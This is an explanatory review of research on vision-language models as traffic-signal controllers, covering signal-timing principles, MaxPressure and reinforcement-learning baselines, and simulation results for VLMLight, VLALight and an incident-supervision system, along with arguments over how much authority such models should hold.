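# Can vision-language models be trusted to manage traffic? Evidence from simulation and from real roads

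## How traffic signals are controlled and where vision-language models come in

Traffic signal control divides green time at a road junction among streams of traffic whose paths cross. For most of its history, it has relied on timers and simple detectors. Since about 2025, researchers have been testing vision-language models (VLMs) as controllers. These models take images or video together with text and produce text. Many junctions already have cameras, and a VLM could in principle use their images to output which traffic should go next. Almost all the tests so far have run in simulators that draw artificial camera images, so it is still unclear whether the results would hold on a real street.

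### A four-arm junction

At an ordinary crossroads in a country that drives on the right, traffic on each of the four arms can go left, straight on or right, which makes twelve movements. A phase is a set of movements that get a green light together because their paths do not conflict. A common arrangement has four phases: east–west straight on, east–west left turns, north–south straight on and north–south left turns. Right turns usually run alongside these phases. The controller decides which phase comes next and how long it lasts.

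Each phase must stay green for a minimum time, because drivers need time to react and because a green that ends almost immediately can cause rear-end crashes. The US Federal Highway Administration's *Traffic Signal Timing Manual*, in an edition since replaced, lists typical minimums of 7 to 15 seconds for straight-on traffic on a main road with a speed limit of 40 mph or less, and 2 to 5 seconds for a left turn.

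After green comes yellow, and usually a short red clearance during which the last vehicles leave the junction before anyone else starts. The manual derives both from simple mechanics. On a level road:

yellow = t + v / 2a

red clearance = (W + L) / v

Here t is the driver's reaction time, v the approach speed, a the braking rate, W the width of the junction and L the length of a vehicle. With the usual values of 1 second, 10 feet per second squared and a 20-foot vehicle, an approach at 30 mph (44 feet per second) needs 3.2 seconds of yellow. A 70-foot junction adds about 2 seconds of red clearance. Each phase change therefore takes about five seconds in which no new traffic starts moving, so a controller that switches too often wastes capacity. It also cannot save time by shortening the yellow. Caltrans' *Steady (Stop-And-Go) Operation of Traffic Control Signals* (2026), a chapter of the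 California transport department's manual, recommends 3 to 6 seconds and forbids varying the yellow from one cycle to the next within a timing plan.

Pedestrians often need more time than cars do. Caltrans' *Pedestrian Control Features* (2026) recommends a walk signal of at least 7 seconds, or as little as 4 where few people cross. Someone who steps off the kerb just as the walk signal ends should still have time to reach the far side at 3.5 feet per second. Where older or disabled people routinely cross, the chapter suggests planning for a walking speed of 2.8 feet per second. A 60-foot crossing takes about 17 seconds at 3.5 feet per second, so with a 7-second walk signal, one person pressing the button can commit the junction for about 24 seconds, regardless of how many cars are waiting.

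Pedestrian push buttons are detectors, and so are the wire loops under the road that register vehicles. Some newer devices detect a waiting pedestrian without a button. A detector places a "call", which signals to the controller that someone is waiting for a particular phase. According to FHWA, a broken detector normally places a continuous call, so its phase runs to the maximum green every cycle, with or without traffic.

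### From fixed plans to MaxPressure

The oldest method, fixed-time control, needs no detectors. Engineers work out a plan from past traffic counts, perhaps with different versions for the morning peak and the night, and the signals repeat it. The method cannot respond to unusual traffic, but it suits city centres, where junctions are close together and a predictable green at one helps traffic arrive on green at the next.

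Vehicle-actuated control adjusts green times to detected traffic, within set limits. Once the minimum green has passed, each arriving vehicle extends the green by a few seconds. The phase ends when a long enough gap appears between vehicles, or when it reaches its maximum length and someone is waiting elsewhere. A phase can be skipped if no one has requested it. Semi-actuated control has detectors only on the minor movements and otherwise keeps the main road green, while fully actuated control has them on every movement. Chen, Fang and Sadeh (2022), in *The Real Deal*, use "adaptive" only for controllers that replace the fixed rules of actuated control with prediction and optimisation.

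MaxPressure is an adaptive rule that researchers often use as a benchmark. *sumoITScontrol* (2026) traces it to Tassiulas's work on routing data packets through wireless networks, which Varaiya later adapted to road junctions. The pressure of a movement is the queue waiting to make it minus the queue on the road it leads into. The pressure of a phase is the sum of its movements' pressures, and the phase with the highest pressure gets the green light.

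In an invented example, 8 vehicles wait on the north arm of a junction, 5 on the south, 9 on the east and 2 on the west. For simplicity, assume that nobody turns, all four arms discharge at the same rate, and there are two phases, north–south and east–west. If no other signals are nearby, the roads leading out count as empty, which is how *OCC-MP* (2024) treats an isolated junction. North–south has a pressure of 8 + 5 = 13 and east–west has 9 + 2 = 11, so north–south gets the green, even though the longest single queue is on the east arm.

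If there is another junction to the south, and 6 vehicles are already queuing on the road that the northern traffic would enter, the pressure from the north arm falls to 8 − 6 = 2. The north–south total falls to 7, so east–west gets the green light. This avoids sending cars into a road with little room for them. The controller counts again a few seconds later; the MaxPressure benchmark in *Decentralized Deep Reinforcement Learning for Network Level Traffic Signal Control* (2020) makes a new choice every five seconds.

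MaxPressure owes its standing to a theorem about a property called "maximum stability". *A Review of Max-Pressure Traffic Signal Control Algorithms* (2026) explains that if any control policy could keep average queues from growing without limit at a given level of demand, MaxPressure can too. This guarantees that queues stay bounded, but they may still be long. The basic rule also ignores how long drivers have been waiting, though some versions keep the phases in a fixed order so that everyone gets a turn.

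Even so, it does well for a method that needs only a handful of additions and subtractions. *PointQ model of an arterial network* (2015) compared it with the existing fixed-time plan in a computer model of one main road carrying extra traffic diverted from a freeway. The method cut the average total queue from 200 vehicles to 75 and the trip between two freeway ramps from 650 seconds to 475. It is therefore a strong competitor to a VLM, provided the queue counts are right.

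### Learning a policy by trial and error

Reinforcement learning replaces the hand-written rule with one that a program learns from experience. Chen and colleagues lay out the usual terms, which can be illustrated with the same crossroads. The state describes the junction at a given moment, here 8, 5, 9 and 2 vehicles waiting and the phase now showing. The action is the signal decision, such as green for east–west. The transition is the change to a new state with new queues, which depends partly on chance. The reward is a number that scores the result, such as the total queue with a minus sign in front. Over many rounds the program learns a policy, a mapping from states to actions, that collects as much reward as possible in the long run, since clearing one junction now may jam its neighbour a minute later. Learning takes far more trial and error than any city would accept on its streets,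 so it happens in a microscopic simulator, software that moves each vehicle by rules for following, lane changing and stopping. Two widely used simulators are SUMO and CityFlow.

In a simulator, the controller can be given the exact state of the traffic, but at a real junction with a camera it has to infer the queues from a partial view.

### What a vision-language model adds, and what it costs

MaxPressure and most reinforcement-learning controllers work from queue lengths, vehicle counts and similar numbers, which don't capture everything happening on the road. Suppose the nine vehicles on the east arm are stuck behind a broken-down van. The count is still nine, so once the north–south queue has shrunk, MaxPressure gives east–west a green that most of the waiting drivers cannot use. Because the queue does not shrink, its pressure stays high and MaxPressure keeps giving it green. A person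 glancing at the camera would see the problem at once, and a VLM might too, even if nobody had programmed a detector for broken-down vans.

Vehicle counts also leave out vehicle type, so an ambulance counts the same as any other vehicle. In *VLMLight*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) had a VLM write a short description of each camera view, covering the lanes, the congestion and any emergency vehicle. However, Caltrans already provides for preemption, in which signals depart from their normal timing for an approaching train, fire engine or ambulance. This weakens the ambulance argument for VLMs, because at a junction with preemption equipment they should be compared with that equipment rather than with a controller that cannot recognise an ambulance.

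The drawbacks of vision-language models are computation, delay and variable output. *VLALight* (Zhang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of 3.9 seconds per decision on two Nvidia H100 data-centre processors. Wang and colleagues report 11.48 seconds for their slowest chain of reasoning and argue that this fits within a 10-second minimum green plus 3 seconds of yellow, which it only just does. But a car at 30 mph covers about 500 feet in 11.48 seconds, so the decision is based on an outdated image of the junction. A delay of a few seconds matters less to a controller that makes a decision every 30 seconds than to one that makes a decision every five.

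A language model usually picks its words with some randomness, so the same picture can yield different answers, whereas MaxPressure always chooses the same phase for the same queues. The model's answer may also be unusable. Zhang and colleagues left one small model out of a comparison because, before they trained it for the task, it could not produce a control action in valid form.

### Four roles

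How much a wrong answer matters depends on the authority that the model holds, and it helps to keep four roles apart.

The most modest use of a vision-language model is to describe the scene to staff. An operator in a control room reads, for example, that a lorry has stopped in the left lane of the east arm, looks at the camera and decides what to do. A false description wastes the operator's time, but an omission is worse if the operator has stopped checking the other screens.

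A VLM can also advise an engineer, for example by proposing a longer maximum green time for the evening peak. The engineer can compare the proposal with traffic counts before applying it, and the VLM does not need to respond within seconds.

Letting a model choose which controller acts is a larger step, because its output takes effect with no person in between. VLMLight works largely this way. A language model reads the VLM's descriptions and leaves routine traffic to a reinforcement-learning policy, but calls in a slower group of language models if it finds something like an ambulance. If the description misses the ambulance, the reinforcement-learning policy stays in control.

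A model has the most authority when it chooses the phase itself. VLALight does this as a vision-language-action model (VLA), which is a VLM trained to output an action, in this case the next phase. In an emergency, VLMLight's language models also choose the phase, subject to a check against the phases currently allowed. Even this authority is limited, since VLALight picks from only four phases and the simulation fixes each green at 25 seconds and each yellow at 5.

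Signals are only part of traffic management. Control room operators also look for incidents, such as crashes and stopped vehicles, and pass information to drivers through roadside signs and other channels. VLMs could be used for both tasks, mostly in the describing and advising roles.

### Two meanings of trust

Whether the model can be trusted involves two separate questions. The first is whether its decisions are safe, meaning that they never create conflicting greens, shorten the yellow, or start the cars while a pedestrian is still in the road. The second is whether its decisions are better than those of the control already in place, usually in terms of delay.

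Safety and efficiency don't always go together in signal control. A green light for an empty road harms nobody but wastes everyone's time. Cutting the pedestrian clearance time would reduce vehicle delay but endanger people on foot. Simulation studies usually measure average travel time, the mean time vehicles take from origin to destination, which reflects very little of what keeps a junction safe. FHWA associates appropriately timed yellow intervals with 36 to 50% less red-light running and 8 to 14% fewer crashes, gains that would hardly show in average travel times.

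Some safety checks are separate from the model. A controller can refuse any phase that is not on its list. Another device, the conflict monitor, detects conflicting greens, and *TEM Chapter 3* (2018), from Florida's transport department (FDOT), allows it to switch the signals to flashing at any time. No comparable device detects decisions that are permitted but poor.

Whether a model is better also depends on what it would replace. FHWA reports that fully actuated control performs best among the conventional modes at an isolated junction. A VLM that beats a fixed-time plan in a simulator may still be worse than the actuated controller that such a junction already has.

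## Three views on how much these models should be relied on

Few people dispute that a vision-language model could be of some use to a traffic department, but views differ on how much authority it should have. Some researchers would let the model choose which phase turns green. Others would leave that choice to a conventional controller and have the model adjust the controller's settings or propose changes to an engineer. The most cautious view is that a city should not rely on a model in either role until someone has shown that it works on real roads.

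These views overlap. Wang and colleagues, for instance, let language models choose the signal phase in an emergency but consider them too slow to run a junction alone.

### Letting the model choose the phase

The first argument for direct control is that, as Zhang and colleagues point out, many junctions already have cameras, which show far more of the scene than wire loops do. On real roads, the queue lengths and vehicle counts that other controllers need may be incomplete or wrong because of gaps in sensor coverage, broken sensors and lost connections. Chen and colleagues describe loops as cheap, accurate and little affected by weather or darkness, but prone to wear.

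Timing plans also go out of date. Miovision (2026), which sells traffic technology, says agencies often retime their signals only every three to five years, at $3,000 to $5,000 per junction. VLALight checks the traffic every 30 seconds, so it doesn't depend on years-old counts.

Wang and colleagues add an argument about rare events. A reinforcement-learning controller is trained to maximize a fixed reward. If that reward is based on average delay, one ambulance among 200 vehicles makes up only half a percent of it, so hurrying the ambulance through barely changes the reward. Designers can add a bonus for emergency vehicles, but they then have to decide how much ordinary delay to accept for an ambulance and fit the bonus into controllers built in different ways. A language model already has the general knowledge that ambulances come first. It can also write down a reason for each choice, which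 Wang and colleagues say makes its decisions auditable. That helps an auditor only if the stated reason actually determined the choice, which a fluent explanation doesn't guarantee.

Direct control would be easier to defend if one model could work anywhere. Zou, Yang and colleagues claim in *Traffic-R1* that a language model that reads only text works unchanged on new road networks and in unfamiliar incidents, and is small enough to run on the kind of chip found in a phone. If the same held for models that read images, cities would not need to train one for each junction, and the amount of computing required would matter much less.

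Supporters can point out that both systems choose only among permitted phases, and that a real junction would also have a conflict monitor. A mistake would therefore probably give a permitted green to the wrong road, wasting perhaps 25 seconds. Zhang and colleagues conclude that such models have "potential" for real-world control. Wang and colleagues see "strong potential for trustworthy and scalable deployment", although they acknowledge that their simulator lacks varied weather and lighting.

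Installed cameras are a weaker argument for VLMs than they seem, because conventional controllers can use cameras too. Chen and colleagues report that agencies increasingly replace failed loops with video or radar detectors, but that video detection becomes less accurate at night and in bad weather. A VLM using the same cameras would receive the same poor images, so it would have to handle them better than existing video detectors do.

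VLALight also discards much of what its cameras show. It reduces the video to four numbers for each lane, which are the vehicle count, the queue length and the recent change in each. In Zhang and colleagues' formulation, the decision step works from these numbers and similar ones from neighbouring junctions. During supervised training, the right answer was the phase with the longest queue whenever that queue exceeded the next longest by at least five vehicles. The decision step would therefore register a broken-down van much as MaxPressure does, so VLALight makes little use of a VLM's possible ability to detect something unexpected. VLMLight's written descriptions preserve more of the scene.

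### Letting it adjust a conventional controller

Wei, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Virtual Traffic Police*, argue for a supervisory role. They object that direct control would force cities to replace or upgrade many devices, and that language models respond too slowly for phase changes. They also worry about hallucination, in which a model makes plausible but false statements. A controller acting on such a statement might give green to a blocked road and worsen the congestion. The objection about speed is the weakest, at least for a controller that decides only every 30 seconds.

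Their alternative is named after the police officer who directs traffic after a crash. A conventional controller still chooses the signal phases, while a language model gives it a description of how the incident has changed the road.

The process starts with a short text description of the incident's time, place and type, such as roadworks on the west arm. The model receives no images. Wei and colleagues assume that the description would come from a VLM analysing camera feeds or from drivers reporting through an app. If the VLM puts the roadworks on the wrong arm, every later step will be wrong too.

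The system then searches a database of past incidents, each linked to its effect on traffic and a suitable response. For example, a closed lane has no capacity, so the controller should give it a weight of zero. The system looks first for incidents with similar descriptions and then for others with similar effects, because a fallen tree and a crash can close the same lane and require the same response.

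Next, the language model receives the incident, the junction layout and the retrieved cases, together with instructions to reason in five steps. It works out what has happened and what the controller is trying to achieve, identifies the affected lanes, interprets the past cases, matches the lanes to the controller's settings and chooses new values. If the controller is MaxPressure, those values are weights, and the controller gives green to the phase with the highest total of

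weight × pressure

added up over its movements. The weight represents saturation flow, the highest rate at which a lane can discharge its queue on green. The simulation assumes 1,800 vehicles an hour per lane, or one every two seconds.

In the example of the van on the east arm, suppose the northern and southern queues have shrunk to 4 and 3 vehicles, while 9 are still stuck on the east arm and 2 are waiting on the west. Ordinary MaxPressure compares 7 with 11 and gives east–west the green. If the language model has set the east arm's weight to zero, east–west scores only 0 × 9 + 1 × 2 = 2, so north–south, where traffic can move, keeps the green.

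In the last step, a second call to a language model checks whether the first call's assumed effect on traffic makes sense, whether its new weights go far enough in the right direction, and whether they apply to the right lanes. The verdict goes into the database, where it can improve the response to later incidents. However, the published algorithm has no step that keeps rejected weights from reaching the controller, so the review can't improve the response to the current incident.

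Wei and colleagues tested the system in SUMO at one isolated junction. In heavy traffic, with a crash blocking a whole arm, the average delay was 306 seconds under MaxPressure and 232 under the system, a 24% reduction. With roadworks, the reduction was only 4%, from 140 seconds to 135. The database already held three past cases of each type.

The system had more difficulty with incidents that had no precedent in its database. In heavy traffic, ambulances lost an average of 97.6 seconds under ordinary MaxPressure. With GPT-4o as the language model, the delay fell only to 71.0 seconds on the first encounter, then to 6.3 on the second. With DeepSeek-V3, it fell to 5.2 seconds and then zero. DeepSeek-V3 did less well in a test with slow elderly pedestrians, where the underlying controller used model predictive control. This method chooses signal timings by forecasting their effect over the near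 future. The share of these pedestrians who finished crossing during the green rose from 19% to 40% on the first encounter and 83% on the second. The system is meant for unforeseen incidents, but it is least dependable on a first encounter, which every unforeseen incident is.

The pedestrian test also shows that a model can do harm even when it doesn't choose the phase. When DeepSeek-V3 adjusted MaxPressure without the past cases or the reasoning steps, the share of elderly pedestrians who finished crossing in time fell from 30% to 4%. A real junction should protect them with a clearance time that no model can shorten. Wei and colleagues describe their language models as "trustworthy", but they leave for future work a safety filter that would guarantee the controller's performance.

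In a slower form of supervision, an engineer decides what reaches the signals. Miovision sells an assistant of this kind, Mateo, which uses generative AI to analyse live and past traffic data, answer engineers' questions and flag junctions that need attention. A separate program then produces the timing plans with a genetic algorithm, which generates many candidate plans and repeatedly combines and varies the best ones. Engineers review a plan before sending it to the signals. If Mateo is wrong, an engineer may spend an afternoon on the wrong junction, but the lights don't change. Miovision's announcement does not mention Mateo reading camera images, so the product is an example of how the work can be divided, not evidence of what VLMs can do.

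This arrangement also makes clear who is responsible for a plan. In the white paper *Leveraging AI in Transportation Engineering*, the Canadian engineer Kostyniuk (2025) finds AI tools useful for work such as drafting memos and interpreting signal-timing procedures, but raises questions about oversight, accuracy and legal risk. An AI group's plan at the Institute of Transportation Engineers (ITE, 2026) likewise combines practical uses with professional accountability.

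An engineer's approval protects the public only if the engineer checks the plan carefully, which becomes harder as proposals multiply. Approval is also too slow for short incidents, such as a van that breaks down at 8.15 and is gone by 8.40. Supporters of direct control can fairly object that requiring it gives up the quick response to unusual events that made the models attractive.

### Waiting for evidence from the road

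Chen and colleagues made an early version of the case for waiting. They wrote in 2022 that, to their knowledge, no city had deployed a reinforcement-learning signal controller, although researchers commonly named deployment as a goal. They wanted to help get learned controllers deployed and were not writing about VLMs, but most of the obstacles they describe also apply to VLMs.

One obstacle to relying on these models is that mistakes at a junction can kill people. Chen and colleagues argue that authorities will not trust a learned controller without assurance that it meets safety requirements and standards such as minimum green times. An engineer can predict what an actuated controller will do by reading its rules, but cannot do the same with a large neural network.

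Simulations also leave out much of what makes a junction difficult. Chen and colleagues cite a survey of 160 papers on reinforcement learning for traffic signals, in which 67% named no specific source for the traffic data their controllers would need. Only three included vehicles other than private ones, and only one included pedestrians. Chen and colleagues consider the picture of the road "sanitized" even in the studies that used simulated camera images. A gain measured without pedestrians is weak evidence of how a controller would perform at a junction that many people cross on foot.

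The US has tested new traffic devices on the road before approving them for general use. When FHWA (2023) revised the national manual on traffic control devices, it included many devices and applications that had succeeded in nearly 200 official experiments, such as a rapidly flashing beacon that improves pedestrian safety. This precedent covers equipment that road users see, not the software that times the signals, but a city could apply the same principle to a controller.

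Recent statements from official and professional bodies are more general. FHWA's *Artificial Intelligence Deployment Center of Excellence (AI COE)* (2026) announces a centre to turn early research into "trusted, scalable AI innovations", with playbooks, datasets and help with procurement. The federal transport department's AI policy (U.S. DOT, 2026) requires human oversight at every stage from design to disposal, but it excludes systems used by recipients of federal funding, so it does not govern a city's signals. ITS America's *AI Applications Guide* (2026) is more optimistic about AI in signal timing but says the benefits also depend on better procurement and data governance. People who favour a supervisory role also want oversight and governance, so these documents only partly support the case for waiting.

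A traffic-light controller that tracks road users in three dimensions went live at a busy California intersection in August 2025, according to U.S. DOT's *San Anselmo using AI-controlled traffic lights at busy intersection* (2026). The department describes the controller as AI-based, but that does not mean it is a VLM.

A city can collect some road evidence without giving the model control of its signals. In shadow running, for example, the model receives live data, but the system logs its decisions instead of sending them to the lights. This partly answers the objection that nobody can gather road evidence if every city waits for it. While cities wait, drivers and pedestrians also lose time every day at badly timed signals.

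Someone can also be concerned about simulation without opposing learned control. The sim-to-real gap is the drop in performance when a controller developed in a simulator is used on real roads. Much of the research Chen and colleagues describe on this gap aims to close it, for instance by varying the simulated conditions during training so that the controller copes better with real ones.

### Five questions that divide them

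**Does performance in a simulator carry over to the road?** Wei and colleagues rely on simulated gains, as do VLALight and VLMLight. If a VLM kept its lead over a well-tuned conventional controller at real junctions, those who want to wait would have less reason to discount the simulations. If it lost much of that lead, the case for direct control would weaken most, because a supervised controller can return to its ordinary settings.

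**Do the models read real traffic video correctly?** If they read it accurately at night, in rain and when a lorry blocks the view, the case for direct control would be stronger. They could also provide the incident descriptions that *Virtual Traffic Police* assumes are available. If they often miss stopped vehicles or report ambulances that are not there, both approaches are hard to justify, and the defensible uses are those in which a person checks the camera before acting.

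**Can software catch a wrong decision in time?** The dispute is over decisions that are legal but leave one arm of the junction waiting far too long or hold up an ambulance. If software could recognise such a decision within a cycle or two and hand the junction to a simpler controller, hallucination would be much less worrying. If it could not, supporters of direct control would have good reason to accept a narrower role for the model, and supporters of supervision would need firm limits on the weights the model can set.

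A trial on real roads in which a VLM chose the signal phases and reduced delay without increasing near-collisions would do more to persuade cautious readers than another simulation. If careful trials found no benefit over existing control, supporters of direct control could argue only for advisory uses. Trials of other learned controllers can show that a city is able to run such software safely, but not that a VLM interprets road conditions well.

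People who agree on every measurement could still disagree about how much evidence a city should require before it gives a model direct control. If shadow running followed by a limited trial is enough, those who want to wait could accept direct control at the junctions that pass. If the city must also rule out rare failures, which may take years to appear, supporters of direct control would have to accept a longer period in which the model only advises, so that an engineer can reject a bad proposal before it reaches the street.

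## What the models have achieved in simulation

The main evidence for direct control comes from two systems, VLMLight and VLALight. In simulation, both beat fixed-time control by a wide margin, but the vision-language model accounts for only part of the improvement. In VLMLight, it matters mostly when an emergency vehicle appears. VLALight's model became a competent controller only after extensive training on traffic.

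### How VLMLight reaches a decision

VLMLight controls a single junction. SUMO simulates the traffic, and a renderer draws the view from a camera facing each arm. At every decision, the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-32B receives these pictures and writes a short description of each direction. It is instructed to judge the congestion, to report ambulances, police cars and fire engines only if they are clearly visible, and not to speculate.

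A text-only language model then picks one of two branches, one for normal traffic and one for special vehicles or unusual conditions.

In normal traffic, a reinforcement-learning policy picks the signal phase. For each of up to twelve movements, it receives seven numbers, including the flow of vehicles, the number of lanes and whether the light is already green. Its input covers the last five time steps, which makes 12 × 7 × 5 = 420 numbers in all. During training, its reward was higher when the average queue was shorter.

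The simulator, not the VLM, supplies those numbers, so a city that installed VLMLight would need working detectors as well as cameras. For the same reason, VLMLight's results in ordinary traffic are mostly evidence about reinforcement learning.

The emergency branch uses a larger text-only model, Qwen2.5-72B, in three steps. It first regroups the descriptions by phase, so that an ambulance going straight on from the west arm is listed as waiting for the east–west phase. It then picks a phase and gives a reason, and finally checks that the phase is permitted. When Wang and colleagues ran the second step alone at one junction, emergency vehicles' trips took an average of 58.9 seconds. Adding the regrouping step cut this to 50.0 seconds.

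### Ambulances gained and other traffic lost a little

Wang and colleagues modelled a large crossroads in Songdo, South Korea, a tighter one in Yau Ma Tei, Hong Kong, and a T-junction in Massy, France. They compared VLMLight with three conventional methods and five reinforcement-learning controllers, of which IntelliLight and UniTSA had the shortest travel times. They also tested Vanilla-VLM, a version in which a VLM describes the scene and a language model always picks the signal phase, with no learned policy for normal traffic.

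The table gives average seconds per vehicle at the two crossroads.

| Controller | Songdo: travel, all vehicles | Songdo: waiting, emergency vehicles | Yau Ma Tei: travel, all vehicles | Yau Ma Tei: waiting, emergency vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-time | 111.73 | 49.53 | 67.63 | 53.17 |
| MaxPressure | 93.65 | 35.38 | 41.36 | 8.83 |
| IntelliLight | 87.12 | 22.12 | 38.07 | 5.17 |
| UniTSA | 86.80 | 22.04 | 38.10 | 5.17 |
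| Vanilla-VLM | 105.48 | 11.05 | 62.45 | 5.86 |
| VLMLight | 87.14 | 7.48 | 39.80 | 2.17 |

At Songdo, emergency vehicles waited 7.5 seconds under VLMLight and about 22 under the best learned controllers, a cut of two-thirds. At Yau Ma Tei, VLMLight cut their waiting time by only three seconds but shortened their whole trip from 33.2 seconds to 13.5. Waiting time includes only time spent below 0.1 metres per second, so it excludes the time an ambulance spends creeping forward in a queue. At Massy, the trip took 45.4 seconds under VLMLight and 54.8 under IntelliLight.

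These are large gains, but the baselines were weak. They did not include preemption equipment or any of the existing reinforcement-learning controllers for emergency vehicles. The test period also contained few emergency vehicles. The result shows that a VLM can spot a fire engine in a rendered image and get it a green light, but not that it works better than preemption.

Wang and colleagues also claim that this priority barely slows ordinary traffic, with average travel time less than 1% above that of the best reinforcement-learning controller at all three junctions. Their figures support this only at Songdo, where the increase is 0.4%. Travel time rose from 38.07 to 39.80 seconds (4.5%) at Yau Ma Tei and from 57.73 to 60.84 seconds (5.4%) at Massy. Average waiting time at Yau Ma Tei rose by 15%. The 1.7-second increase in travel time there is about as large as the variation between runs,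 so the true increase could be lower than 4.5%, but a result this noisy can't show that it is below 1%. The abstract of the final version, published in the NeurIPS 2025 proceedings, still gives the figure as less than 1%.

A delay of a second or two per driver may be acceptable if it gets an ambulance through faster. The delay is unavoidable if it comes from holding other traffic while a real ambulance passes, but not if the VLM is mistaking delivery vans for ambulances. Wang and colleagues do not separate these two causes at these junctions, but they attribute some of the delay with a weaker VLM to false alarms.

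Vanilla-VLM, which lacks the learned policy, had an average travel time of 105.48 seconds at Songdo, only slightly better than fixed-time control and clearly worse than MaxPressure. At Massy it was slower than fixed-time control, averaging 81.18 seconds against 75.84. Its results at Songdo also varied widely, with a spread of ±17.28 seconds, more than three times VLMLight's. Typical runs there ranged from about 88 seconds, as good as the best learned controllers, to about 123, much slower than fixed-time control. Even so, it kept emergency vehicles' waiting time at Songdo to 11 seconds. In these tests, the general-purpose models were good at noticing emergency vehicles but poor at allocating green time in ordinary traffic.

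### How much depends on the model that looks at the pictures

Wang and colleagues replaced each of VLMLight's models in turn, and replacing the VLM made by far the biggest difference. With a smaller model from the same family, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, emergency vehicles at Songdo took 76.1 seconds instead of 49.9. That is slower than the 69.7 seconds they took under UniTSA, which gives them no special treatment. Wang and colleagues think the smaller model probably missed some of the emergency vehicles. Travel time for all vehicles also rose, to 92.7 seconds.

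The text-only steps depended less on model size. A 7-billion-parameter language model chose between the branches about as well as a model ten times its size, with emergency trips at Songdo averaging 49.8 seconds. If VLMLight fails, the most likely cause is a wrong description at the start, since every later step works from that text.

These replacements include the only tests of a closed commercial model inside either system. Wang and colleagues tried OpenAI's GPT-4o in each role. When GPT-4o wrote the descriptions, emergency trips took 48.1 seconds at Songdo, 13.0 at Yau Ma Tei and 45.2 at Massy, slightly shorter than with the original VLM, but travel time for all vehicles was slightly longer at all three. When GPT-4o instead chose the phases in the emergency branch, emergency trips took 49.4, 13.1 and 44.6 seconds, also slightly shorter than with the original model. Using GPT-4o to pick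 the branch made little difference. GPT-4o dates from 2024 and never ran a junction in ordinary traffic, so these results are little guide to how a current commercial model would do if it chose every phase.

Later figures for VLMLight are less favourable in ordinary traffic. Wizwand's *Traffic Signal Control on Yau Ma Tei, Hong Kong* (2026), a public leaderboard, lists VLMLight at an average of 45.42 seconds, behind MaxPressure at 41.36 and a reinforcement-learning "backbone" at 39.54. If the backbone is the learned policy without the language models, adding them made the average 15% longer. A newer VLM controller, ReasonLight, averaged 41.05 seconds, about 4% longer than the backbone. The leaderboard gives only averages and does not explain how its runs differed from those of Wang and colleagues, so its figures deserve less weight than the original tables. Like those tables, however, they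 do not support a loss below 1%.

The advantage for emergency vehicles held up better. On Wizwand's *Traffic Signal Control on Massy, France unseen emergency vehicle priority scenarios* (2026), their average wait is 2.0 seconds under VLMLight and 2.5 under ReasonLight, against 12.3 under the backbone. A related design, described in *Incorporating vision-based artificial intelligence and large language model for smart traffic light control* (2025), achieved smaller reductions, cutting average waiting time by just over 5% in normal traffic and by 20% in a scenario with emergency vehicles.

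### How VLALight works

VLALight uses one small model, built on the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5-4B, to read the video and choose every phase, with no separate policy for routine decisions. Identical copies of the model control all the junctions in a network.

Each decision has two stages. In the first, the model turns six frames from each of four cameras into four numbers for each lane. In the second, it uses those numbers, a record of how long each movement has gone without a green light, and information about neighbouring junctions.

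Information from neighbouring junctions comes in two forms. One is a camera frame from a connected junction, which the model uses to estimate how many vehicles are about to arrive. The other is vehicle and queue counts from the junctions upstream, with the expected driving time from each. This information lets the model prepare for a group of cars that the junction's own cameras cannot yet see.

The model then chooses between a fast mode, in which it names a phase immediately, and a slow mode, in which it first writes out its reasoning. In one fast decision, nine vehicles were queuing for the north–south straight-on phase, and no other phase had nearly as many. In one slow decision, 20 vehicles were waiting to go straight on east–west, while two north–south phases had 19 each. The neighbour information showed another 19 vehicles on their way to join the east–west queue, and the model chose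 that phase.

Zhang and colleagues trained the model in two rounds. In the first, which was supervised, the model learned to reproduce correct answers. The simulator supplied the true vehicle counts, and a larger language model that could see those counts generated examples of reasoning.

The second round was reinforcement learning. The model produced six decisions for each traffic situation, three fast and three slow, and the simulator played out each one. A decision scored well locally if it shortened the queue at its own junction over the next 30 seconds. It scored well for the network if the total queue across all junctions was shorter after 90 seconds. The model lost points for badly formatted answers and for long ones.

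Because these scores have different scales, the training converts each one into a distance from the average of the six alternatives:

relative score = (score − average) / standard deviation

Suppose, in an invented case, that the six decisions shorten the local queue by 2, 4, 4, 5, 7 and 8 vehicles. The average is 5 and the standard deviation is 2, so the best decision gets (8 − 5) / 2 = 1.5 and the worst gets −1.5. The four relative scores then combine as

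total = local + 0.5 × network + format − 0.5 × length

and the training makes decisions with a high total more likely. This round used traffic from only two of the seven datasets on which Zhang and colleagues later tested the model.

### VLALight against controllers with perfect information

The seven datasets cover three road networks, with 12 junctions in Jinan, 16 in Hangzhou and 196 in New York. The competitors include CoLight, a reinforcement-learning controller that shares information between neighbouring junctions, and LLMLight, a language model that picks signal phases from written traffic counts. *CoLLMLight* (Yuan, Lai and Liu, 2026) extends LLMLight's approach so that neighbouring junctions cooperate. The table shows the average travel times, in seconds, that Zhang and colleagues measured on five of the datasets.

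| Controller | Jinan 1 | Hangzhou 1 | Hangzhou 2 | New York 1 | New York 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-time | 459 | 544 | 464 | 1,464 | 1,667 |
| MaxPressure | 271 | 306 | 305 | 1,215 | 1,467 |
| CoLight | 272 | 309 | 308 | 1,032 | 1,256 |
| LLMLight | 264 | 300 | 296 | 1,052 | 1,347 |
| CoLLMLight | 265 | 295 | 294 | 1,009 | 1,264 |
| VLALight | 267 | 295 | 296 | 976 | 1,240 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, untrained | 720 | 527 | 464 | 1,621 | 1,783 |
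| Qwen3.5-9B, untrained | 930 | 768 | 616 | 1,770 | 1,910 |

Zhang and colleagues measured travel time, queue length and waiting time on each of seven datasets, and VLALight came first in 16 of the 21 comparisons. It led in 13 of the 14 comparisons on queue length and waiting time, and in three of the seven on travel time.

In Jinan and Hangzhou, VLALight's travel times were only 1 to 4% shorter than MaxPressure's, and the simulation put MaxPressure at a disadvantage by fixing every green at 25 seconds. MaxPressure can update its decision every five seconds, but here it had to wait 30. Zhang and colleagues also don't report the spread for their averages, so a lead of 1% could be due to chance.

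However, the simulator gave MaxPressure and the language models that read text exact counts, which no city has. VLALight had to work out its counts from video with a limited view, and it still finished within about 1% of the best of them on Jinan 1. This is the most encouraging result for VLMs in either study, because it suggests that cameras and a small trained model could replace perfect detectors with little loss of performance. But it applies only to rendered video, which has no rain, glare or darkness.

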